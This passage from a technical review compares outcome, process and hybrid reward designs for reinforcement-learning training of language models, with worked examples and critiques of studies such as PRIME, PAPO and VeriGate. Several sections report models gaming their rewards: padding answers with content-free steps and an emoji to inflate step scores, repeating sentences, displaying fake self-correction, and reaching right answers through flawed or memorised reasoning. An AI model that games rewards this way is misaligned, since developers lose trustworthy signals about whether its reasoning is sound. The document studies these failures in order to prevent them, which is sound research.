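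Blind guessing can't explain this, because AIME answers run from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Informed guessing might explain it. For a problem whose answer is 468, the researchers list 13 of the model's candidates, and 12 of them are multiples of 13. That looks more like combining numbers from the problem than remembering its answer. The researchers describe the link with memorisation as a correlation.

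There is stronger evidence that models store such answers and that training can bring them out. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen2.5-Math model after training with meaningless rewards, such as rewards for wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose. The model became more confident of the correct answers to those problems while getting worse at predicting the text as a whole. This combination didn't appear on a benchmark free of leaked problems. Yan and colleagues could strengthen or suppress the effect by adjusting particular neurons. Qwen3-8B, a close relative of the model in the Miracle Steps study, also showed signs of having memorised test problems, while Llama and OLMo models didn't. Ordinary outcome rewards may not bring out memorised answers to the same extent.

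### Training with rubrics

To discourage flawed solutions, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each of about 9,000 training problems. They trained a small scorer, the Rubric Reward Model, to reproduce Gemini's marks, and used its mark in place of the outcome reward without changing the rest of the training. The scorer gives one mark to the whole response, mostly for the reasoning, whereas a PRM scores each step.

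The rubric-trained model beat the outcome-trained one on AIME 2024, MATH500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, both in right answers and in right answers with solutions that Gemini judged sound. The largest reported gain was on AIME. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the share with at least one right answer rose from about 58% to 84%. On about a fifth of the problems, the rubric-trained model therefore reached the right answer only through flawed solutions. Miracle Steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for harmless slips.

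These figures probably make the change in a typical response look larger than it was. One sound solution in 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved. The tally of error types also leaves out responses that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, including flawed ones, which a rubric reward can't discourage.

The difference was smaller when people marked about 860 solutions with right answers to test Gemini as a judge. They found flaws in 38% of those from the outcome-trained model and 33% of those from the rubric-trained model, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini was stricter than the human markers and rejected 17% of the solutions they accepted, but it was about equally strict with both models.

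Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The researchers chose 32 problems that their small model had solved only through bad reasoning and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 did best, with flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini did worst, with 12 of 25. Since o4-mini often left out steps, some of its reasoning may have been better than it looked.

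### A claimed proof that step rewards exclude shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a theoretical reason to expect these results. They define a shortcut as a pattern that predicts the answer on the training problems without the reasoning behind it, such as a familiar wording. Their argument about outcome rewards rests on two assumptions:

- Once the shortcut is known, valid reasoning adds nothing to the prediction of the reward.
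- The shortcut is much easier to learn than the reasoning.

A model can then earn full reward while representing only the shortcut, and training tends to find that solution first. More data of the same kind won't help, because the shortcut works there too. For step rewards, Chen and colleagues also assume that a shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps. Under that assumption, a model that relies on a shortcut loses reward along the way, so no optimal policy relies on one.

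The first assumption is plausible for memorised problems and for the puzzles that models solved just as well without writing out any reasoning. It doesn't fit problems where the validity of the reasoning is a good predictor of the reward. In Xie and colleagues' sample, for example, valid reasoning succeeded about 92% of the time and invalid reasoning about 25%.

The assumption about intermediate steps is nearly circular. It also doesn't account for a policy that recalls the answer and then writes a valid derivation to go with it. Every step would earn its reward even though the answer didn't depend on any of them, so step rewards can make such a trace valid without making it faithful.

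The theorem also has a technical problem. It describes the training goal as maximising the mutual information between each step and its reward, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A policy whose steps were always valid would score zero, because a reward that never varies carries no information. The proof instead uses the probability that each step is valid, which is a more sensible goal but requires a scorer that can identify valid steps.

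Chen and colleagues respond that an imperfect scorer is good enough as long as the bad steps it misses aren't the shortcuts the policy takes. They don't show that this would remain true during training. Bad steps that the scorer misses earn reward, so training could well push the policy towards them.

Their experiment tested whether models can follow an unfamiliar rule. Each model solved 472 MATH problems as written, then solved versions with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 makes 20. Under the changed rules, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 79.2% to 43.6% with outcome supervision, but only from 81.1% to 73.4% with process supervision. A smaller Qwen model and a Llama model showed the same pattern. The outcome-trained models often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one.

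This large difference is the kind the theory predicts. But Chen and colleagues give few details of the training and don't say where the step scores came from. If the process-supervised models also saw different training examples, those examples, rather than the type of reward, might have made them more adaptable.

### How well the scorer has to judge

Opponents can accept that steps matter and still doubt that the available scorers judge them well enough. Suppose that a scorer accepts every valid trace and a share φ of the invalid ones. The expected process reward is

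$$R_{\text{process}} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varphi$$

This is the earlier formula with φ in place of ε. The policy can now raise its reward by reasoning better or by writing invalid steps that the scorer accepts. A process reward is less open to exploitation only if φ is smaller than ε and stays smaller as the policy learns. On a hard problem with an open-ended answer, luck can raise ε only so far, but φ has no comparable limit.

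The model may have exploited the criteria in the version of Xie and colleagues' training that gave criteria scores to whole responses. The average number of self-correcting phrases per response rose from 0.9 to 25.4, and 48.1% of attempts at AIME 2025 problems got caught in repetitive loops. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to display effort because the criteria rewarded it. However, the untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of attempts, and they don't report the rate for a model trained with outcome rewards alone.

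The scorers' inaccuracy is a more direct reason for doubt. Mang and colleagues tested how well several scorers could identify flawed solutions that still reached the right answer, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Their Rubric Reward Model scored 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing PRM, but 17.6% of the right-answer solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

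## Adding the two rewards together

The simplest hybrid is the weighted sum:

$$R = \lambda\,R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The process weight λ ranges from 0 (outcome-only training) to 1 (process-only training). When the two signals disagree about a response, λ determines which one prevails.

### What the weight does to the four responses

The table applies the formula to the four answers to the train problem.

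| Response | Outcome reward | Process score | R, λ = 0.1 | R, λ = 0.5 | R, λ = 0.8 | Advantage, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and sound | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 | +1.37 |
| B: right but flawed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| C: wrong but fluent | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.36 |
| D: wrong and poor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | −1.37 |

With λ at 0.1 or 0.5, both right answers earn more than both wrong ones, and A earns more than B. With λ at 0.8, C's wrong answer earns 0.64 and B's right answer earns 0.44. The mean reward is 0.54, so GRPO reinforces C and discourages B. In general, C earns 0.8λ and B earns 0.3λ + (1 − λ), so C earns more than B whenever λ exceeds 2/3.

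A wrong answer gets a higher combined reward than a right one when the process weight λ is greater than 1/(1 + d), where d is the wrong answer's process score minus the right answer's. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, d can't exceed 1, so right answers always get a higher reward than wrong ones in the same group when λ is below 1/2.

A small process weight gives much less protection when every answer in the group is wrong. Each response's reward is then its process score times the weight λ, and λ cancels out when GRPO standardises the rewards. A weight of 0.01 therefore produces the same advantages as process-only training. Such groups are common on hard problems, so training there can still be mostly process-only even with a small weight. Dr. GRPO avoids the cancellation because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

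The same cancellation happens when every answer is right. It is more desirable in this case because the process scores rank the right answers by their reasoning and can't promote a wrong one.

### A sweep of weights on a small model

In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues compared five settings of λ on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model made five attempts at each training problem, and the process reward was the share of matched steps. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems and, for four of the six models, examined the traces on 45 of those problems.

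| Training | Accuracy, % | Valid traces | Matching steps | Difference from reference length, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only (λ = 0) | 53.8 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 3.64 |
| λ = 0.1 | 49.3 | – | – | – |
| λ = 0.5 | 57.4 | – | – | – |
| λ = 0.9 | 61.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 3.49 |
| Process only (λ = 1) | 63.7 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 6.49 |

Accuracy rises with the process weight except at λ = 0.1, and no mixture is more accurate than process rewards alone. The ranking by trace validity is different. A trace is valid if it has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. Process-only training produced valid traces on 10 of the 45 problems, compared with 18 for outcome-only training, 25 for the untrained model and 27 for the mixture with λ = 0.9.

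In the paper's table, process-only training had lower step validity than outcome-only training and a length further from the reference. The abstract reports the opposite on both measures. Process-only training also had the lowest share of matching steps, although that is roughly what it rewarded. The model's traces had become long and sometimes repeated steps, despite the penalty for excess length. Palandye and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify errors, and it often found contradictions in the traces. A small outcome reward seems to have limited these problems while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points.

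Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers call the differences indicative rather than statistically confirmed. With 1,319 test problems, the ten-point accuracy gap is too large to be due to which problems were chosen, but repeated runs might differ by several points. The dip at λ = 0.1 could easily be the result of one unlucky run. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but that doesn't explain why the conflict would do most harm where one signal has little weight. On the 45 traces, the gap between process-only training and the 0.9 mixture is too large to be chance, while outcome-only training isn't clearly different from either.

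The "process only" reward may also include the final answer. The last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution normally gives that answer, and the paper doesn't say that step matching excludes it. The test problems have 3.7 reference steps on average. If the last step counts, the answer supplies about 32% of the process reward for a trace as long as its reference. Process-only training would then already be a hybrid, and the 0.9 mixture would base nearly 39% of its reward on the answer.

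The process reward also drew on worked solutions, which outcome-only training never used, so part of its advantage may come from extra information about each problem. The sweep is reasonable evidence that a very small model learns easy arithmetic faster when a program can check its intermediate results. It provides little evidence about learned scorers, which most developers would need for harder problems.

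### Early attempts with learned scorers

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had already found that simply adding the two rewards can work badly when a learned model scores the steps. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with Proximal Policy Optimization. They gave 5 points for a right answer and added a PRM's score of at most 1 for each step.

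On the MATH test, the model answered 24.9% of the problems correctly before training and 30.6% after training with the verifier alone. Adding an ORM's score left the result at 30.6%, presumably because an estimate of correctness adds nothing once the verifier has checked the answer. Adding the PRM's step scores cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

The step scores were summed, so six well-scored steps could be worth more than a right answer. The policy learned to write many short steps with little or no content. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, one model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", each of which scored above 0.95. It then wrote single words and an emoji, and scored 146 points in total.

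A weighted sum of averages divides the total by the number of steps, which removes the most obvious incentive to add steps. But Gao and colleagues found that a solution could still outscore the reference solution by repeating its last sentence often enough. Standardising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

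They proposed two remedies. If s_k is the PRM's score for step k and η is a chosen threshold, the new step rewards are

$$\text{Clip: } \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0) \qquad\qquad \text{Delta: } s_k - s_{k+1}$$

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's process reward and caps the result at 0. With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets −0.7. Because no step gets a positive process reward, adding filler steps can never raise the total.

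Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no reward from Delta because the verifier covers it. Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. Extra steps in the middle would change the individual rewards but not the total. From the second step onwards, the rewards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Each step therefore gets credit for its own quality and for the final answer, but not for the number of steps that follow.

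The remedies, which bound the step scores, stopped the collapse in these runs, but the gains over the verifier alone were small. With Clip and Delta together, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 31.4%. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the average gain on MATH was about 0.4 points when the models always chose the most probable next token, and one model got slightly worse. When the models sampled their answers at random, all six improved, by 1.2 points on average.

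### A scorer that learns along with the policy

Another weakness of a PRM trained in advance is that its training data covers only some kinds of solution, while the policy keeps producing new ones. Updating an ordinary PRM would require new step labels throughout training. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), avoids the need for these labels by using a scorer that learns from final answers alone.

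The scorer comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It consists of two language models that start out identical. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other learns. The score of token t is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the probability that the learning model gives the token after the text so far, π_ref is the frozen model's probability, and β is a constant, 0.05 in PRIME. A token scores about +0.035 if the learning model gives it twice the probability that the frozen model does. The score for the whole response is the sum of its token scores, and training adjusts the learning model until that sum predicts whether the answer is right. This also divides the prediction among the tokens.

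PRIME repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a verifier checks the answers.
2. The trainer drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The scorer rates every token, then learns from the same solutions and verdicts.
4. For each token, the trainer adds up the process scores from there to the end, after subtracting a baseline from the other three responses. It then adds the response's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other three.

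The last step adds the two parts with no adjustable λ, since β already sets the size of the process part. The trainer computes the two parts separately because mixing the raw values can make training unstable.

Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 28.8% across seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. After 240 training steps, outcome rewards alone had raised the average to 36.9% and PRIME had raised it to 41.0%. The largest difference was on MATH-500, where PRIME scored 78.2% and outcome rewards alone scored 73.2%. The two tied on AIME 2024. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40% as many steps. Each step took 28% longer because of the scorer, so PRIME was about twice as fast overall.

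In a separate run of 800 steps, PRIME stayed ahead and finished with an improvement of 3.7%. With 16 solutions per problem, the improvement was about 4.4%. These comparisons used the RLOO algorithm, which measures each response against the average of the others. PRIME also helped with three other algorithms, though the gain with GRPO was only 1.7 points, from 36.1% to 37.8%.

Continually updating the scorer made a clear difference. Cui and colleagues trained one scorer beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then froze it. At first it was highly accurate at telling right responses from wrong ones, but it became less accurate as the policy changed. Scorers that kept learning became more accurate. The best policy came from a scorer with no advance training, which gave every token a score of zero at the start.

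PRIME is better evidence for detailed credit than for step labels. Its scorer learns which tokens tend to appear in responses with right answers, not whether each step is valid. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data didn't improve the scorer. Because the scorer learns from the verifier's results, PRIME has no direct way to discourage flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. Cui and colleagues compare accuracy and speed, so their results don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

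They use potential-based reward shaping to argue that the scores should be harmless. If each step's reward is the change in some running estimate, the rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie have a similar result on step advantages. But the shaping guarantee requires the running estimate to end at the same value for every response. In PRIME it ends at the scorer's rating of the whole response, which varies, so a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly keeps a bonus. Updating the scorer should shrink such bonuses, because the verifier soon marks those responses as wrong, but no theorem guarantees this.

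The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) raises a related objection to summing the scores of all later steps: errors in the scores accumulate, and the policy can exploit steps whose scores are too high. PURE, which also adds process and outcome signals, transforms the step scores first to limit this.

### Adding advantages instead of rewards

*PAPO* (March 2026) moves the addition to a later stage. A weighted sum combines the rewards and then applies GRPO's formula once. PAPO applies the formula to each signal separately and adds the resulting advantages:

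$$A_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{out}} - \mu^{\text{out}}}{\sigma^{\text{out}}} \;+\; \frac{r_i^{\text{proc}} - \mu_C^{\text{proc}}}{\sigma_C^{\text{proc}}}$$

The outcome mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, while the process mean and standard deviation cover only C, the set of responses with right answers. The process term is zero for responses with wrong answers, and for all responses if fewer than two have right answers.

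In the train example, the outcome part is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. The process scores of A and B are 0.9 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the process part is +1 for A and −1 for B. The totals are +2 for A, 0 for B and −1 for both C and D. Training therefore reinforces the sound solution (A), neither reinforces nor discourages the lucky one (B), and discourages the two wrong ones (C and D) regardless of how fluent they are.

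Separate standardisation exaggerates small differences. If B had scored 0.89, it would still have received −1. PAPO's coarse process score limits this problem. A judge model compares the whole response with a reference solution and gives it 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor faults or 1 for fully correct work. Like the rubric marks of Mang and colleagues, this score rates the reasoning as a whole, without scoring each step separately.

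The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. When the judge's marks were the only reward, the model's score rose to 44.0% and then fell to 2.4% as its responses grew longer. By the end, its responses to hard problems drifted into memorised solutions to unrelated ones. The other versions remained stable.

| Reward | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench, % |
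|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3 |
| Outcome × process, standardised once | 46.7 |
| Separate advantages, process part standardised over all responses | 49.6 |
| PAPO: separate advantages, process part over right answers only | 51.3 |

In the third version, wrong answers have a process score of 0, so none of these rows is a plain weighted sum, in which a wrong answer can earn process credit. The comparison still shows that separate standardisation accounts for more of the gain than limiting the process part to right answers.

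The researchers attribute much of PAPO's success to groups in which every answer is right. During outcome-only training, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, while PAPO kept it at around 44%. But multiplying the rewards, which gained only 0.4 points, gives the same advantages as PAPO in these groups, because every process score is multiplied by 1. PAPO's extra benefit must therefore start in mixed groups, where the difference between right and wrong answers otherwise outweighs differences in reasoning.

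The improvement was more robust than most in this area. Averaged over three runs, PAPO raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 35.3% to 38.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 54.3% to 59.8% with a 14-billion-parameter one. It scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks, including tests of science and programming. These figures compare each method's best checkpoint. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter runs, accuracy with outcome-only training fell from 45.0% to 43.0% by the end, while accuracy with PAPO ended at 49.7%, close to its peak of 50.0%.

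Controls also suggest that the judge's marks were informative. Replacing them with random marks lowered final accuracy to about 38%, and rewarding length among right answers lowered it to 40.5%. Three people marked 332 solutions with right answers, and their majority vote agreed with the judge on 94.6% of them. A larger judge with a finer scale raised PAPO's best result to 54.7%.

There is less evidence about the reasoning itself. On problems that both models solved, 47.7% of the PAPO model's responses explicitly checked the work, compared with 22.7% after outcome-only training. However, a response that includes a check can still contain an invalid step. As in the rubric experiments, the judge also saw reference solutions, which may have given the PAPO model knowledge that the outcome-only model lacked.

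### When a weighted sum helps

A plain weighted sum makes most sense when wrong answers contain partial work that can be checked reliably. The GSM8K sweep came close to this, because a program compared numbers with a worked solution. A response like C could earn process credit only for calculations that were part of that solution. That may be why a process weight of 0.9 worked, even though wrong answers can outscore right ones at much lower weights.

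The case for adding the two rewards is much weaker when the process reward comes from a learned scorer. Gao and colleagues needed two corrections to get a small gain, and Ye and colleagues found that a weighted sum did worse than outcome rewards alone. Lowering λ only partly helps, because GRPO restores the process signal to full strength when every answer in a group is wrong. Those are also the groups where the policy can gain most by exploiting the scorer's errors, since the verifier gives every response the same reward. PRIME did better by retraining its scorer against the verifier, but its step scores were then no longer independent of the verifier.

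If the aim is to improve the reasoning behind right answers, there is little reason to reward fluent steps in wrong ones. PAPO's results support keeping the outcome and process rewards on separate scales and applying the process reward only to right answers. The drawback is that a nearly correct solution to a hard problem earns nothing for its good steps.

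## Letting the final answer decide when steps count

If a hybrid reward is a weighted sum of step scores and a final-answer reward, high step scores can offset a wrong answer. Many researchers think a hybrid should never allow this, because a policy can exploit a learned scorer much more easily than a verifier. In their designs, the effect of step scores on training depends on whether the final answer is right.

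Agrawal and colleagues found a reason for this caution when they compared a PRM's scores for right and wrong responses. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many right responses scored low on OlympiadBench and especially on the DAPO-MATH training problems. The PRM was therefore least reliable on hard problems, where a verifier alone also gives the policy the least to learn from.

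### Correctness gates

The table shows the advantages that three kinds of correctness gate would give the four answers to the train problem. A wrong answer gets 0 under all three.

| Gate | Reward for a right answer | A: right and sound | B: right but flawed | C: wrong but fluent | D: wrong and poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Process score | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Bonus | 1 + process score | +1.33 | +0.60 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
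| Strict | 1 if every step is valid, otherwise 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The product gate gives rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0. B's reward happens to equal the group's average, so its advantage is zero. If D had been a second sound solution with a score of 0.9, the average would have been 0.525 and training would have discouraged B. The bonus gate still reinforces B, though less than A, while the strict gate discourages B as much as the two wrong answers.

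Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, use a gate of the bonus type. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns

$$s = 0.6 + 0.4\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p}{4}\right)$$

where p is a judge model's mark for the reasoning, from 1 to 5. Right answers therefore earn between 0.7 and 1. The training set has 105 problems, each with three linked questions. During training the policy sees solutions to the first two questions as hints for the third, but at test time it gets no hints. The third question usually asks for a proof, so the judge also decides whether the answer is right. This makes the gate itself a learned scorer, although it agreed with human markers on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses.

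Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses got a process mark of 3 or more, and 3 is the highest mark the judge's instructions allow for a wrong answer. Accuracy on the 46 test problems was 45.7% with the gate, 41.3% with a softer gate that gave wrong answers some credit, and 39.1% with a plain sum. The gate's lead was therefore two problems over the softer gate and three over the plain sum.

The gaps are also close to the noise level. Tu and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem, so GRPO's formula always gives the higher reward +1 and the lower one −1, however small the difference. Changing the weight from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 should therefore have no effect under the gate, yet accuracy fell by about three points in both cases.

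If the plain sum used the same weights, a right answer would still always outscore a wrong one, so the sum would differ from the gate only when both responses were wrong. The ablation would then test whether to reward the better of two wrong answers, and doing so seemed to hurt in this small experiment.

Most of the improvement over ordinary training seems to have come from the hints. When Tu and colleagues kept the gated reward but supplied hints from unrelated problems, three models did about as well as they did after GRPO without hints. The study therefore supports gating a process score if a developer uses one, but gives little evidence that the gated score itself improves accuracy. Multiplying the process and outcome rewards also added little in PAPO's experiments.

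A larger gain comes from programming. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, a method first known as Posterior-GRPO, have the policy write its reasoning and then its code. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the formula is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\cdot R_{\text{proc}}$$

R_out is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. R_proc is a learned score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning as a whole. To train the scorer without human labels, the researchers had a larger model write a piece of reasoning, an improved version of it, and a version with a subtle flaw, such as a factual error or a logical gap. The scorer learned to score the better version in each pair higher.

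Across nine coding scores, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after outcome-only GRPO and 58.5% after training with the gated reward. One problem asks for a function that recognises perfect squares. The outcome-trained model did not account for negative numbers, so its code passed the basic tests but failed a stricter set, whereas the model trained with the gated reward addressed them from the start.

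The outcome-only baseline makes this a better test than most, but the gain is uneven. The largest gain was on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, from 58.5% to 68.3%, apparently four more problems out of 41. On the hard problems, the two models tied. The scorer was also fairly weak: on 219 pairs of reasoning processes that people had checked, it rated the better one higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because of the gate, its mistakes can change how strongly training favours one working program over another, but they can't add reward to a program that fails.

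*StructReward* applies a gate to questions about images and avoids a learned scorer by matching the policy's intermediate results against a reference solution. *StructReward* gives the reward as

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

R_steps is the share of the response's steps whose results match a reference step, in order and without reuse. R_cons is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the stated answer. On the train problem, A would earn 1.21 and B 0.78. B's second line gets credit because it ends in 240, as the reference does, even though 50 × 4 isn't 240. C and D would earn 0.10 for formatting.

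Dividing by the number of steps in the response removes the incentive to add filler, but it can also reward a policy for leaving out its reasoning. If a response's only step is to give 240, that step matches and the response earns the full process reward. Training on longer examples beforehand and a penalty for drifting from them should work against this.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points for models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But these gains are measured against the models before any of this training, which also included 5,000 worked examples and exercises in finding errors. The experiments didn't test an outcome-only version or one without the gate, so they can't show what the gate contributed.

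Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching, and found that simply adding the reward terms failed while gating them by the quality of the answer helped. The original reward added points for relying on retrieved text and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training reward kept rising. Verma then multiplied all the terms for search behaviour by f·σ(f), where f measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a perfect match.

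The smooth gate stopped the exploitation, although it also removes the penalties for wasteful searching when the answer is wrong. Verma warns that the gate works only if enough answers are at least partly right. On a task where nearly all answers are wrong, the gate stays shut and the policy gets no signal.

### A fallback for groups of wrong answers

VeriGate uses process scores in exactly the groups where a gate removes them. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses gives no outcome signal is

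$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term covers groups where every answer is right, and the second covers groups where every answer is wrong. With eight responses per group, the two terms add up to 0.8% when p is 0.5 and 43% when p is 0.1. Almost all of the 43% comes from groups where every answer is wrong. Doubling the group to 16 responses would cut the 43% to 19% but require twice as much sampling.

Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so on 41.7%. On DAPO-MATH, the shares were 82.9% and 79.2%. One pass of training with outcome rewards lowered these figures by only 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points.

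The MATH figure for the larger model is surprisingly high. After outcome training, that model solved 61.7% of MATH-500 problems on a single attempt, so the figure would mean that it almost never solves nearly all of the problems it missed. Some groups may have failed because answers were cut off or misread, in which case the fallback would be applied to a formatting problem as if it were a lack of ability.

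If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, it adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the response and standardises these totals across the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the score of step k in response i, S_i is the number of steps, and c̄ and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of all the totals. Agrawal and colleagues prove that uniformly raising or rescaling all of a problem's totals doesn't change the advantages, so a policy whose style has this effect can't exploit the PRM that way.

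It doesn't remove the incentive to write more steps. Suppose two wrong responses have two and four steps, and every step scores 0.8. The first step of the longer response gets an advantage of about +1.7, while the first step of the shorter one gets −0.2. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* standardises the step scores before adding them, so here it would give every step the same neutral score.

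In the train example, the group contains both right and wrong answers, so VeriGate gives A and B +1 each and C and D −1 each. B gets full credit even though it reached the right answer only because its errors cancelled out. If all four responses had been wrong, training would have favoured those with better-scored steps, like C. The method therefore addresses the lack of signal on hard problems, but not the problem of right answers reached through bad reasoning.

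Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves average accuracy over outcome-only GRPO by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These are averages of the relative gains on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model (from 24.8% to 27.8%) and 1.6 points for the larger one (from 42.0% to 43.6%). About 70% of the larger model's relative gain comes from AIME 2024, where it solved one more problem out of 30, raising its accuracy from 6.7% to 10.0%. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, averaged 26.6% with the smaller model.

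The ablations make a stronger case for the gate than for detailed step credit.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy on six benchmarks, % |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | 24.8 |
| One PRM score per response, always on | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per response, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7 |
| Summed step scores, always on | 21.7 |
| Unsummed step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 25.3 |
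| VeriGate: summed step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8 |

A single PRM score was very harmful as a reward, but restricting it to groups of wrong answers made it better than outcome-only training. Giving each step its own credit added only about one more point, and only with the summed scores. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues added the verifier's result to the step scores on every problem. Giving the verifier's result more weight brought no consistent improvement.

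They also trained the smaller model only on MATH problems that it had failed to solve after one pass of GRPO. Average accuracy was 14.9% with outcome rewards and 24.7% with VeriGate. On GSM8K, the model trained with outcome rewards scored 49.4%, far below the 71.1% it reached when trained on the full MATH set. Long training on problems that provide no useful signal may therefore harm the model, and process scores seem to prevent much of that harm.

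To check whether the reasoning improved, Agrawal and colleagues scored responses with a second PRM that was not used in training. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the policy trained on PRM scores alone. The training PRM gave VeriGate the lower score, 0.20 to 0.51, so VeriGate had adapted less to that PRM's quirks. But fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were right, so the higher score from the second PRM is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

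VeriGate and H²R have conflicting results on whether to reward the better of several wrong answers. VeriGate's result comes from much larger test sets, and its PRM scores individual steps, whereas H²R's judge rates how well-structured the whole response seems. A wrong response can contain correct steps worth reinforcing, but a score for overall structure doesn't identify them.

### Different rules for right and wrong responses

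A fallback ignores process scores whenever a group has at least one right answer. PROGRS, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, uses them in every group but treats right and wrong responses differently. It adds a process term to each response's ordinary outcome advantage:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\tilde{S}_i, \qquad \tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

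S_i is the response's process score and S̄_wrong is the average score of the wrong responses in its group. Subtracting that average means wrong responses get no bonus overall. In the researchers' data, wrong responses had an average process score of about 0.56, so most of them would have received a considerable bonus without the subtraction.

In one problem, the task is to find the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, although the true maximum is about 0.81. Its tidy working still scored 0.736. Wrong responses in the group averaged 0.643, so this one got a bonus of only 0.093.

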